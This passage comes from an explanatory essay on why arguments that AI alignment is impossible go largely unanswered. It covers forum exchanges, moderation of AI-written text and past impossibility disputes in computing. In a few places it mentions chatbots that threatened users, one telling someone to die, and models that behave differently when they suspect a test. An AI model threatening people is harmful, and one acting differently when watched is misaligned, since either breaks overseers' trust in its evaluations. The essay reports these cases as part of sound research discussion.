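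The scoring is also uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check. Scoring errors could change the three small categories a good deal, but real engagement is probably still scarce.

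The two fields share many problems, including opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though their researchers often have different aims. An ethics researcher might want an explanation that helps someone challenge an automated decision, while a safety researcher might want one that helps an engineer monitor the system. Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Safety papers discuss attackers who tamper with an agent's reward signals, and ethics papers discuss what people can do when software treats them unfairly.

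The fields meet most directly on value alignment. Methods for learning rewards from people appear in 25% of the bridging papers and 37.5% of the confrontational ones, but only 10% of the disengaged ones. The bridging papers use these methods to address questions such as whose values a system should follow. Some confrontational papers express doubt that plural and disputed values can be combined into a single target, which is close to the arguments of Mishra and Spizzirri. At least one impossibility claim is therefore part of the debate between the fields, though in very few papers.

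Both sides also write about the limits of testing. Of the papers outside the disengaged category, about three-quarters in each field discuss what evidence a safety claim needs. Only six consider whether systems that are safe individually might be unsafe together, as in the example of the forty hospitals. None of the bridging or confrontational papers covers making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

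### The safety community and its neighbours

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined four of the AI safety community's activities: running web forums and giving career advice, forecasting, writing research papers, and holding prize competitions. (Shazeda Ahmed also worked on the audit of 94 alignment papers.) They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. These groups include people interested in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

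Some critics of alignment use the same channels. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote their essay on prediction for a contest, and Ellen has answered objections to substrate-needs convergence at length on forums. Roytburg and Miller would miss these exchanges because they left out forum posts, journals and preprints, which is a large omission for this subject. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many alignment researchers now gather on the forum LessWrong, and some publish their findings there first. People on the forums may therefore discuss impossibility more than the conference papers suggest. Ahmed and colleagues don't measure this because they chose to describe the safety community in depth rather than compare it with others.

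### Barriers to research with people

Some disputes over values need evidence about people, such as whether patients accept a hospital's rationing rule. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about collecting data directly from people through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. Researchers of every kind wanted to do more of it.

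For serious problems that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than other methods. Among technical researchers, the difference was about 0.42 points. Technical researchers worked across disciplines less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers. Uncertainty about methods held back technical and governance researchers about equally, and sociotechnical researchers much less.

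The most serious barriers were practical, above all a lack of time and money. One researcher had to abandon a $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. One interviewee with technical training avoided studies with human subjects for fear that colleagues would dismiss such work as "woman" research.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so their interviewees were probably more interested in such research than most researchers are. Those who never attend such events may be further apart. Still, the survey is evidence against the simple view that technical researchers see no value in studying people.

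### The division over impossibility is a different one

Like many safety researchers, Yampolskiy fears that a superintelligence will destroy humanity, but he thinks nobody can control one. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "AI containment" and "loss of control", so a paper arguing that containment is impossible would count as safety research, as would a paper proposing a way to achieve it. If a researcher from each side wrote a paper together, the network would record a link within one group, even though the two disagree about whether containment is possible.

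Landry and Ellen are just as hard to assign to one community. They share the safety community's concern with extinction, but they reject its main project and have little to do with the usual subjects of AI ethics. Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem as members of the alignment community, and many ethics researchers do not claim that alignment is impossible.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the alignment and ethics camps are stereotypes, since the two groups overlap, disagree internally and leave out many views. They think one basic difference is whether people will ever build AI that nobody can control. The alignment side generally expects this to become possible eventually, while the ethics side considers it very unlikely, or even impossible, in the foreseeable future. Yampolskiy agrees with the alignment side about this danger,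 but his conclusion about alignment sounds more like that of Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues (2024), who called value alignment impossible as a purely technical task. Two people can thus agree that alignment is impossible while disagreeing about what AI will be able to do, what the main danger is and what "alignment" means.

### What researchers believe, and whom they cite

Surveys that ask researchers directly whether alignment can be solved are hard to find, and most cover related questions instead. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports median answers of 20% and 30% to two questions about risk. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that roughly two-thirds of alignment researchers seem to support pausing or slowing AI development. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked experts to imagine a world that had avoided catastrophe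 and explain what people had done to prevent it. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible could answer that people never built the dangerous system.

Estimates of risk are a poor substitute for asking researchers whether alignment is possible in principle. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Yudkowsky also expects disaster, but he thinks alignment is possible in principle. Someone else might think a superintelligence would be impossible to align and still give a low estimate because they don't expect anyone to build one.

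*What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that researchers typically assert in one confident sentence that alignment is solvable in principle, sometimes with a loose analogy. This is anecdotal evidence from a critic, since the post's author supports Sandberg's attempt to formalise Landry's argument, but it does fit Yudkowsky's analogy with ReLU. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* may lead to better evidence. It put questions to a panel of 15 alignment researchers, and a promised report will compare their answers with those of forum readers.

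Citations could show whether alignment researchers at least know the impossibility papers. Roytburg and Miller left citations out because they consider them a noisy measure of how people receive ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded whether each paper refers to the other field, but not whether it cites a particular argument. So neither study can show who cites Alfonseca and colleagues, Yampolskiy or Landry, or whether those who do are disputing the work, supporting it or only using it as a reference for the risks of AI.

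Counting citations would not show how many papers reply to the impossibility arguments. Of the papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection that refer to the other field, around 85% are still classed as disengaged, mostly because they mention it only in passing. If people cite the impossibility papers in the same way, very few of the citations could be replies. Somebody would have to read each citing passage to judge whether it addresses the argument.

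## Why the strongest arguments go unanswered

Keyword counts and co-author networks show that researchers with different views of AI seldom engage with one another, but they can't show what happens when someone reads part of an argument and decides not to answer it. With Forrest Landry's work, the people involved left an unusually full record of this.

### How researchers received Landry's argument

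Remmelt Ellen now defends Landry's theory of substrate-needs convergence, but he disliked it at first. He found the draft ambiguous and Landry suspiciously sure of himself, and he put it aside because he was busy running research programmes. A mutual contact, who also had doubts, later persuaded him to start summarising it. When Ellen questioned Landry in a three-hour call, some answers made sense, but others seemed like a "word salad" of terms that Landry defined using one another. Landry dismissed many of the follow-up questions as tangents.

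After months of work, Ellen decided that Landry's definitions were sensible and had only seemed strange because they were unfamiliar. Ellen wrote seven summaries, but each needed a lot of one-to-one explanation before even a few patient readers could follow it. He warned people not to expect a short, precise and intuitive version.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied to this account that he had read only a little of Landry's writing and didn't intend to engage with it deeply. He predicted that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery", but allowed that this might reflect a blind spot in that community. A critic later repeated the prediction in the comments on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*.

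Christiano followed links that promised to show why AI safety is impossible and reached an essay by Landry. In it, Landry claimed complete certainty that aligning AGI is completely impossible, and compared the essay's method to Galois theory, the branch of algebra that explains why no general formula solves fifth-degree equations. The essay relied on a term that Christiano couldn't find explained anywhere, and it neither gave a proof nor said where to find one. Christiano said he very much wanted to find an argument of this type.

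Christiano also objected to the essay's content. The essay argued that AI affects the world in ways too complicated to predict, but people can't predict the long-term effects of having a child either, and nobody concludes that they shouldn't have one. Ellen answered that a child needs the same conditions as other people, whereas AI hardware needs conditions that would kill people. The difference is relevant, but his complaint was that the essay had left out the steps that would establish it.

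Much of the remaining exchange was about standards of proof. Ellen accused Christiano of a double standard, because Christiano had once written that it "feels" as if people should be able to avoid egregious misalignment however the facts turn out, and readers had accepted that without proof. The accusation is partly fair, because people do build research programmes on that hunch, though a hunch needs less support than a claim of certainty. Ellen also argued that Christiano would have dismissed Kurt Gödel if Gödel had published only an outline and a startling conclusion, but Gödel published a proof that other logicians could check.

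Landry said he had deliberately worded the claim of certainty provocatively, to identify readers who cared more about social signals than about reasoning. But the wording also put off a reader who had just said he wanted such an argument. Christiano replied that people may reasonably call an argument a proof if they expect they can turn it into one, but that this was not that kind of argument. He asked for a link to the explicit proof, if there was one.

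The critic in the comments on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* read a little further into the work. He objected to Landry's nonstandard use of the word "proof" and complained that understanding Landry to Landry's satisfaction would require reading a 517-page book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*. He had scanned a 134-page version and could make no sense of it. He had also read about 50 pages of Landry's articles, which he found fairly coherent but oddly worded and far too confident. Ellen said that reactions like this had led him and Landry to replace "proof" with "formal reasoning". Ellen also asked why Anders Sandberg would be working with Landry if Landry were a crank, even though Ellen was urging readers not to rely on authority.

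The critic then objected to the argument itself, saying that errors also occur in semiconductor factories but don't build up until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines correct them. Ellen replied at length that today's factories depend on living workers, whereas self-sufficient machinery would not. Nobody answered Ellen, who remarked that the discussion had stopped just as it reached the actual argument.

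Such a silence is hard to interpret, because people may stop replying when they are busy, bored or think they have already made their point. Another forum user, who had argued that capitalist competition makes alignment structurally impossible, complained of getting silence and then downvotes, and called it "emotional rejection".

Christiano and the later critic both used shortcuts, as every reader must. Suppose 1,000 manuscripts claim to prove something important in unfamiliar language, and five of them are sound. A reader who judges by style might reject 98% of the bad ones and, because unfamiliar work often reads like the work of a crank, 60% of the sound ones. That leaves about 20 bad manuscripts and two sound ones. The reader's chance of picking a sound one rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 11, which saves a lot of time, but three of the five sound arguments go unread.

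In another discussion, a researcher put the chance that Landry's writing was crankery above 90%, and Ellen asked about the remaining few per cent. Ellen has a point. Even a 5% chance that AGI must eventually kill everyone would justify paying a few competent sceptics to read the work carefully and publish what they found, though it wouldn't oblige every alignment researcher to spend months on it.

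### The cost of reading across fields

The responses to Landry's theory became more useful as other people made it easier to read. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen left out the formal reasoning and most of the special vocabulary. One reader then quoted the sentence they disagreed with and explained how an aligned AI might avoid the danger it described. Ellen said in his reply that he had already tried to summarise the theory more than ten times.

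Even this version left some readers unsure of the main point. One wrote on LessWrong that, as far as they could tell, the key claim was that machines and people need different environments. That is part of the theory, but it matters only if nobody can control the machines' effects, which Ellen regards as the claim to settle. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* went further and numbered the premises. When a reader objected that the argument depended on assuming a superintelligence couldn't control its own systems, the author could reply that the reader was rejecting premise 5, not premises 1 and 2. The two still disagreed, but they knew their dispute was over premise 5.

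These versions had different readers, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it is still good evidence that the effort of reading mattered. That effort doesn't explain why the factory discussion ended, though, because Ellen's reply there was about a page of fairly plain English.

Alignment researchers also expect outsiders to read a lot. LessWrong's moderators have described the site's core readings as more than half a million words long, and they expect newcomers to know the standard replies to familiar objections. Half a million words take about 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute, which is about as long as Landry's book would take at 15 pages an hour. A sociologist who wants to know which objections alignment researchers consider stale therefore has roughly as much to read as Landry's critics do, though the sociologist at least has thousands of people to ask for help.

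### What LessWrong screens out

LessWrong's staff review every new user's first submission. *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists their standard reasons for rejection, including introductory-level writing about AI, muddled reasoning, failure to address earlier discussion, and an opening that doesn't make the main point clear. The staff say their judgement is fallible and they often disagree among themselves, so they publish what they reject and invite people to challenge the decisions. According to *LW moderation* (2023), they enforce a higher standard when more newcomers arrive.

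Language models have made the screening much stricter. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. Established users could submit it after substantial editing, and the policy suggested spending at least a minute per 50 words. Under the newer rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, writers must put AI-written text in labelled blocks, and software checks for unlabelled AI text. A moderator said that about a dozen posts a day were obviously AI-written, and that the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or at most about a minute each.

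LessWrong automatically rejected an essay that gave three independent arguments that alignment is impossible. One drew on Gallie's idea that people never stop disputing concepts such as fairness. The rejection notice was a standard list of conditions that did not mention this argument or identify which condition the essay had failed. It required authors to write their posts themselves, not to develop their ideas in long chats with a language model, and to avoid certain topics, such as AI consciousness, "emergence" and new interpretations of physics. Another of the essay's arguments concerns values that emerge during training, so the topic may have counted against it, but an essay defending alignment could have broken the same rule.

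The same system rejected an essay by James Miller, an economics professor at Smith College who has written on LessWrong since it began. The essay, written with AI help, argued that AI will destroy most jobs. Readers had given a score of 156 to an earlier article of his that was also written with AI help. The software evidently doesn't exempt insiders, and it also rejects essays that aren't about whether alignment is possible. But when Miller complained, a moderator explained how to label the text so that the software wouldn't reject it. A newcomer can complain too, but is less likely to know that complaining might help.

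A rule that ignores an essay's conclusion can still affect some groups more than others. Scholars from outside the field, or those who write in a second language, may rely more on AI to make their work sound familiar to the forum's readers. They may also have fewer other places to post it. A preprint server for the social sciences, after receiving many AI-generated papers, paused submissions about AI for 90 days, including theories about its future. It exempted empirical studies of AI in society and papers that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted, so a new theoretical argument that alignment is impossible would have had to wait.

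Screening may explain why some newcomers never get a reply, but not what happened to Landry. LessWrong published Ellen's posts, and Christiano and others read at least some of the work before they dismissed it. Screening also doesn't apply to critics such as Alfonseca and Arvan, who published in academic journals.

### What the press adds

Alignment researchers might ignore impossibility results because they hear about them through exaggerated headlines. Replacing "nobody can guarantee perfect safety" with "safe AI is impossible" makes the research sound easy to refute. In three prominent cases, much of the exaggeration came from the researchers who published the results rather than from reporters.

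Alfonseca and colleagues called their paper "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained", a title that could serve as a news headline. Readers learn only from the definitions that blocking everything the machine does would not count as containment.

Arvan wrote his own popular account for Scientific American. The subtitle, which an editor may have written, calls alignment "a buzzword, not a feasible safety goal", but Arvan himself says in the text that safety researchers are "attempting the impossible". He begins with chatbots that threatened their users, including a Google model that told someone to die. These incidents show that models misbehave, which no developer denies, but they don't show that his proof is correct. The headline is "AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals", yet near the end Arvan allows that society could get adequate behaviour from AI.

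Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues called attempts to enforce uniform alignment "futile", but the press office at King's College London announced their work in more careful terms.

Publicity may even help an argument get an answer. The Cambridge researchers published their reply to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks of the press coverage, and it addressed the paper's assumptions as well as its title. Landry's notes got no press coverage, and few people outside the forums had reason to examine them. Exaggeration probably makes some researchers less willing to read on. Landry's claim of complete certainty had that effect on Christiano, but that claim did not come from the press.

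### What counts as a good argument

LessWrong's moderators want writers to make predictions, define their terms and state their uncertainty, preferably in numbers. In the discussion of Miller's essay, a reader contrasted this with academic practice, in which scholars make the best case they can for a thesis and rely on others to attack it. The forum expects writers to attack their own arguments first. By that standard, a philosopher who presents three independent proofs and no probabilities may seem careless, although this would be normal in many philosophy journals.

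Ellen applies a different standard again, holding that reasoning from premises is necessarily black and white because a conclusion either follows or it doesn't. He therefore thinks readers should check whether the premises fit the world and whether each step follows, and accept the conclusion if they find no fault. A forum reader is more likely to attach a probability to each step. If each of the nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 39% chance. Such a reader could reject a claim of certainty without finding a particular mistake. To Ellen, that looks like a refusal to follow the logic.

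Each side also thinks the other has the burden of proof. When a reader of *The Control Problem* said that an aligned AI would be extremely robust, Ellen answered that the reader had to prove it, because a mistake could kill every species on Earth. The critic in the discussion of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* said that anyone who claims to demonstrate a scientific fact must present it in a clear and standard way.

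Both sides are right, but about different questions. A company that wants to build a potentially dangerous machine should have to show that it is safe, even if nobody has proved that it can't be. A theorist who wants others to believe an impossibility theorem should have to present it in a form they can check. When people confuse these questions, each side can treat the other's silence as a concession, Ellen because nobody has refuted the argument and his critics because nobody has demonstrated the claim.

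Alignment researchers get similar treatment from people who think their fears are exaggerated. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. They wrote the essay for the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. A reader objected that the three writers would accept only empirical evidence, and that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated this way of avoiding an argument. Ellen made much the same complaint about Christiano, but here outsiders find the safety community's case too scattered to answer.

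### Careers and money

Researchers whose careers depend on alignment have a reason to want it to be possible. The rejected essay blames funding and other institutional incentives for the field's belief that alignment is achievable. Ellen reports that he and Landry approached dozens of safety researchers, and that most were immediately sceptical and then found reasons not to read further. A grant investigator had warned them that researchers would be too biased against the conclusion to work through a formal theorem.

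Immediate scepticism is weak evidence of bias, because people also react that way to claims that are very probably false. The field also tolerates the conclusion that alignment is impossible, at least when someone expresses it in familiar terms, which is evidence against the bias explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $170,000 to support Landry's formal work. Christiano said he wanted to see an impossibility argument, and another forum user thought a correct one would make him "ecstatic", because he could stop working on approaches that were bound to fail. *Substrate Needs Convergence* appears on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, although the theory it explains implies that the only safe course is never to build AGI. Armstrong and Mindermann proved and published an impossibility theorem themselves.

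Incentives may still affect how hard people look for such results. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen points out that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research, had spent tens of millions of dollars on technical work that assumes a solution exists. He suggests spending a few million to investigate whether a solution is impossible. This would be a sensible hedge even for a funder who thinks Landry is wrong, because the result would affect the value of all the other work they fund. A funder could also test for bias directly by giving researchers two arguments with the same hidden flaw but opposite conclusions, and seeing in which argument they found the flaw more often.

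Critics have interests as well. "Impossible" attracts more attention than "difficult", and a grant to formalise a theory is easier to renew if the theory still looks promising. Ellen says he has no motive to make unsubstantiated claims, because they would only put his career at risk. That may well be true, but he has also spent years on the theory and would find it painful to give up.

Some critics now have their own venue. The suggested reading for Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* includes writings by Yampolskiy, Sandberg, Ellen and Landry, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest and ending with Landry's essays. Sandberg's paper on the limits of control is listed as "forthcoming". A workshop like this gives its members patient readers who already know the vocabulary, but it can't show whether the arguments would persuade people who don't share their conclusions.

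### Easy targets on both sides

Critics often attack a standard that few alignment researchers accept. Haider, for example, describes five obstacles to complete control of an AI, which would include predicting everything it does. The obstacles are incompleteness, indeterminacy, unverifiability, incomputability and incorrigibility. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks only for "a significant chance of there being any survivors". Haider's obstacles would matter to him only if they also ruled out meeting this much lower standard.

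The rejected essay has a similar weakness. Much of it is about the fantasy of getting values right once and for all, which Russell and Gabriel also reject. It also considers systems that only follow instructions, and argues that they can't avoid values because an instruction such as "be helpful" already contains a value judgement. This is a good point about vague instructions, but it has little force against a specific one such as "stop dispensing morphine".

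Alignment researchers also have some arguments that are easy to answer, and the one from Rice's theorem is among the easiest. The standard reply, that the theorem is about arbitrary programs and engineers only need one that works, is short and mostly right. In the discussion of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, the critic guessed that Landry and Sandberg would prove something like Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem, which would be only slightly relevant to AI because its premises were too strong. He thought the same of the average item in Yampolskiy's list of impossibility results, and offered examples. He may have been right about all of them, but this kind of reply doesn't apply to Santos-Grueiro, whose argument is about what test results can show about a single system, or to Spizzirri, whose argument doesn't need any theorem about programs.

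Some researchers now work on the problem of testing by studying how models behave when they suspect a test. But most of them treat the problem as one more obstacle to good evaluation, and seldom ask whether it could prevent anyone from ever establishing that a capable system is aligned. Disputed values get less attention. Gabriel, Conitzer and colleagues, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have written serious responses, but most of the papers in the audit of alignment research didn't define "values".

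Whether an argument gets answered may depend as much on its form as on its quality. A theorem's assumptions are explicit, so a competent reader often needs only an afternoon to find the one that doesn't hold for real systems. Spizzirri's claim that fixed values will fail as the world changes can't be answered by pointing to a single false line. Somebody would have to build a system that keeps up with changing values and watch it for years, which is much harder than writing another reply to an argument based on Rice's theorem.

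## What happened to earlier impossibility claims in computing

Some earlier impossibility claims in computing are old enough that we know how they turned out. Arguments that nobody could prove real programs correct started two angry disputes, in 1979 and 1988. A 2016 theorem about fair predictions drew attention from several fields almost immediately. Many people thought a 1969 book about neural networks had proved more than it had. These three cases help to test whether an argument's form affects how people reply to it.

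### Proofs that nobody would read

By the 1970s, researchers such as Tony Hoare hoped to prove programs correct as mathematicians prove theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that this hope rested on a misunderstanding of mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a proof because colleagues read it, look for mistakes, rewrite it and use it elsewhere. In one case, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's. Opinion shifted only when a third group produced a proof supporting the American result.

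De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would give a program's verification the attention mathematicians give to proofs. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification, which no one would read, and concluded that verification was "bound to fail". They also pointed out that somebody has to turn what users want into a formal specification, and that no proof covers this step. The requirements can be complicated, as with the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. De Millo and colleagues thought programmers should aim for reliability rather than perfection, as bridge engineers do.

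This claim was mostly about what people will do, so it is a weaker kind of impossibility than Turing's. Many readers were delighted with the article. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979), a business manager called it the first he had enjoyed in the journal since joining the association in 1973. Another correspondent cited a survey of 69 data-processing departments, which spent 48% of their staff time maintaining and enhancing software. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17% of that time, or about 8% of the total. Much more went on changes that users had asked for, which no proof of correctness would have prevented.

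Maurer, a defender of verification, conceded the point about specifications. He distinguished program correctness (the program meets its specification) from specification correctness (the specification is what users want), and said only the first can be proved. A verified program might still post a cheque for $0.00 if its specification didn't rule that out. But Maurer thought computers could check the tedious proofs, just as compilers had taken over the tedious work of translating programs into machine code. He estimated that a computer could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in under two hours.

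The magazine also printed a letter from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport as a rebuttal, although Lamport mainly wanted the magazine to stop publishing algorithms without any argument that they worked. In a later note on that *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he complained that De Millo and colleagues had compared a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he added that there had been quite a few of them.

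### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer turned the practical objection into one of principle. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are abstract, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and we learn how physical systems behave from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". For example, a hospital might have a perfect proof that its software never exceeds the limit on morphine, but a faulty memory chip could still corrupt the stored limit.

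Ten verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to Communications of the ACM. One of them was Nancy Leveson, whose "curse of flexibility" critics of chatbots now cite. The ten said that Fetzer had attacked a parody, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee, and that the editors should not have published his piece as a serious article. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised such a guarantee. He nicknamed the ten "The Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots. The editor, Peter Denning, replied that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision. He printed the attack in full, gave eight more pages to other letters and Fetzer's response, and announced a special section on the best work in verification.

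Taken literally, Fetzer's claim also has a very short refutation. In *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) suggests choosing a specification that is logically true whatever happens. Every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. The refutation is correct, but such a proof gives no assurance about what a program will do, and Fetzer was concerned with guarantees that people could use.

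The logician Jon Barwise made more progress by asking what the proofs were about. His *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) described a "Fallacy of Identification", the mistake of treating a mathematical model as the thing it represents. A proof of correctness concerns a model of a computer. Fetzer was right that it applies to the physical machine only as far as the model fits, and that no proof can establish that it fits. But the same is true whenever people apply mathematics to the world, and engineers still use equations to design bridges. Models of computer chips are better than most, because people designed the chips and know how they are supposed to work.

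Barwise worried more about the people and surroundings a program interacts with. Many errors occur because nobody anticipated a situation, such as a pharmacist typing milligrams into a field meant for micrograms. Modelling users' beliefs and habits is far harder than modelling a circuit. Dickson and Ammann's recent dispute over proofs about AI systems involves the same problem.

Even this peacemaking article misquoted Hoare. He had written that people can deduce the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" from its text, and Barwise left those words out. The mathematician Richard Dudley noticed that Fetzer had discussed the passage without mentioning the omission. Barwise attributed the error to an ellipsis that had disappeared from his drafts. He added that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or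 a mathematical model of them.

### MacKenzie on two kinds of proof

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the dispute without trying to pick a winner. In *Proof and the computer* (1996), he distinguishes formal proof from rigorous argument. A formal proof is a series of steps that follow fixed rules, so a machine can check it, and its authority comes from logic. A rigorous argument convinces trained mathematicians, and its authority comes from mathematics. De Millo and colleagues had mathematicians' arguments in mind when they denied that verifications were proofs, while Maurer wanted steps that a computer could check, so both could claim to be defending proof.

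MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) draws on dozens of interviews, including ones with Hoare, Dijkstra and De Millo. Brian Hayes, reviewing it in American Scientist (2002), wrote that MacKenzie lets both sides argue their case on whether proof is a matter of logic or a social process by which people reach agreement. The book also follows the pressure for dependable computers from organisations that could not tolerate mistakes. In 1960, for instance, an American early-warning system misidentified the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack.

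A dispute over the meaning of "proof" eventually led to a lawsuit, which MacKenzie (2003) discussed in a talk at Princeton as the first of its kind. Britain's Ministry of Defence had developed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where failures could kill people, and claimed to have proved its design correct. A company that had licensed the chip disputed this claim and sued the ministry in 1991, but went out of business before a court could rule. Avra Cohn, who had worked on the proof, was careful about its limits, but buyers heard only that the chip was proven. The ten researchers cited Cohn's account of those limits against Fetzer, and Fetzer praised it in his reply, although Cohn had publicly rejected his analysis. MacKenzie urged specialists to resist the commercial and regulatory temptation to claim certainty.

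Thirty years after the first dispute, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, could point to verified hardware, a verified optimising compiler called CompCert, and verified parts of operating systems. They accepted that people develop proofs and programs socially, but thought computer checking could help them do it. A reader of Lipton's *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) recalled that outside researchers had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with random programs, and had found no errors of the kind they found in the middle stage of every other compiler they tested.

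The pessimists were therefore wrong that nobody could verify a substantial working program, though they were right that it would be difficult and that specifications would remain a problem. Lipton has mixed feelings about the 1979 paper but still asks who proves that the specification is correct, and he quotes a colleague's remark that verified large software systems are rare. AI has since made such proofs much easier to write. Groce, in a review of MacKenzie's book, thinks the paper probably contributed to a "proof winter" in research funding, in which case it would have delayed some of the work that later refuted it.

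### The fairness theorems of 2016

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended it using a different but also reasonable test of fairness, saying that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

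Later that year the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) why software like this will usually fail at least one such test. Suppose it flags some people as likely to reoffend. Its precision is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and its miss rate is the share of reoffenders it fails to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom it flags anyway. If *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of the whole group who reoffend, then:

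false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. The software has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
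| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The formula gives the same answers, 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the second. A person who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, although the software is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders.

A developer could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5% by flagging fewer people. With precision still at 0.8, the software would flag 25 people by mistake and 100 correctly, and miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. The developer could not raise the second group's rate to 20% at the same precision, because that would require 160 mistaken flags and 640 correct ones in a group with only 200 reoffenders. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the software makes no mistakes. In the same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan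 and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for software that gives risk scores.

Computer scientists began to speak of the "impossibility of fairness", but the subject involved law and social science from the start. "Disparate impact" is a term from American discrimination law, and the 2017 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* cites a model sentencing code from the American Law Institute as well as research on race and reoffending. In 2019 the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argued that the problem is prediction itself, because any method that learns from an unequal past will project that inequality into the future. In another paper that year, the lawyer Andrew Selbst, the sociologist Janet Vertesi and three colleagues, including computer scientists, argued that fairness is a property of a whole social setting and that studying an algorithm on its own leaves out most of that setting.

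These critics could accept the arithmetic and still object to how people used it. Ben Green, in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), agrees that each of the conflicting definitions captures something desirable, but thinks the result seems to leave reformers stuck only because they look at a single decision. They could instead ask why the base rates differ and what happens to the people the software flags. If those people were given help getting to court instead of being jailed, the false-positive rates would still be 20% and 5%, but the difference would do much less harm. If better housing and schools brought both base rates down to 20%, both false-positive rates could be 5%.

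Green does not refute the theorem, despite the promise of escape in his title. A judge who has to decide tomorrow about two groups with different base rates still faces the trade-off. Green objects that the formula takes base rates and penalties as given, although governments can change both.

### What Perceptrons did not prove

A perceptron, in its simplest form, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines cannot do certain tasks. In the best-known example, the machine must output 1 if exactly one of two switches is on. When both are off, the total is zero and the output must be 0, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each switch's weight must exceed the threshold by itself, because the machine must output 1 when only that switch is on. The two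 weights added together then also exceed the threshold, so the machine outputs 1 when both switches are on, although it should output 0.

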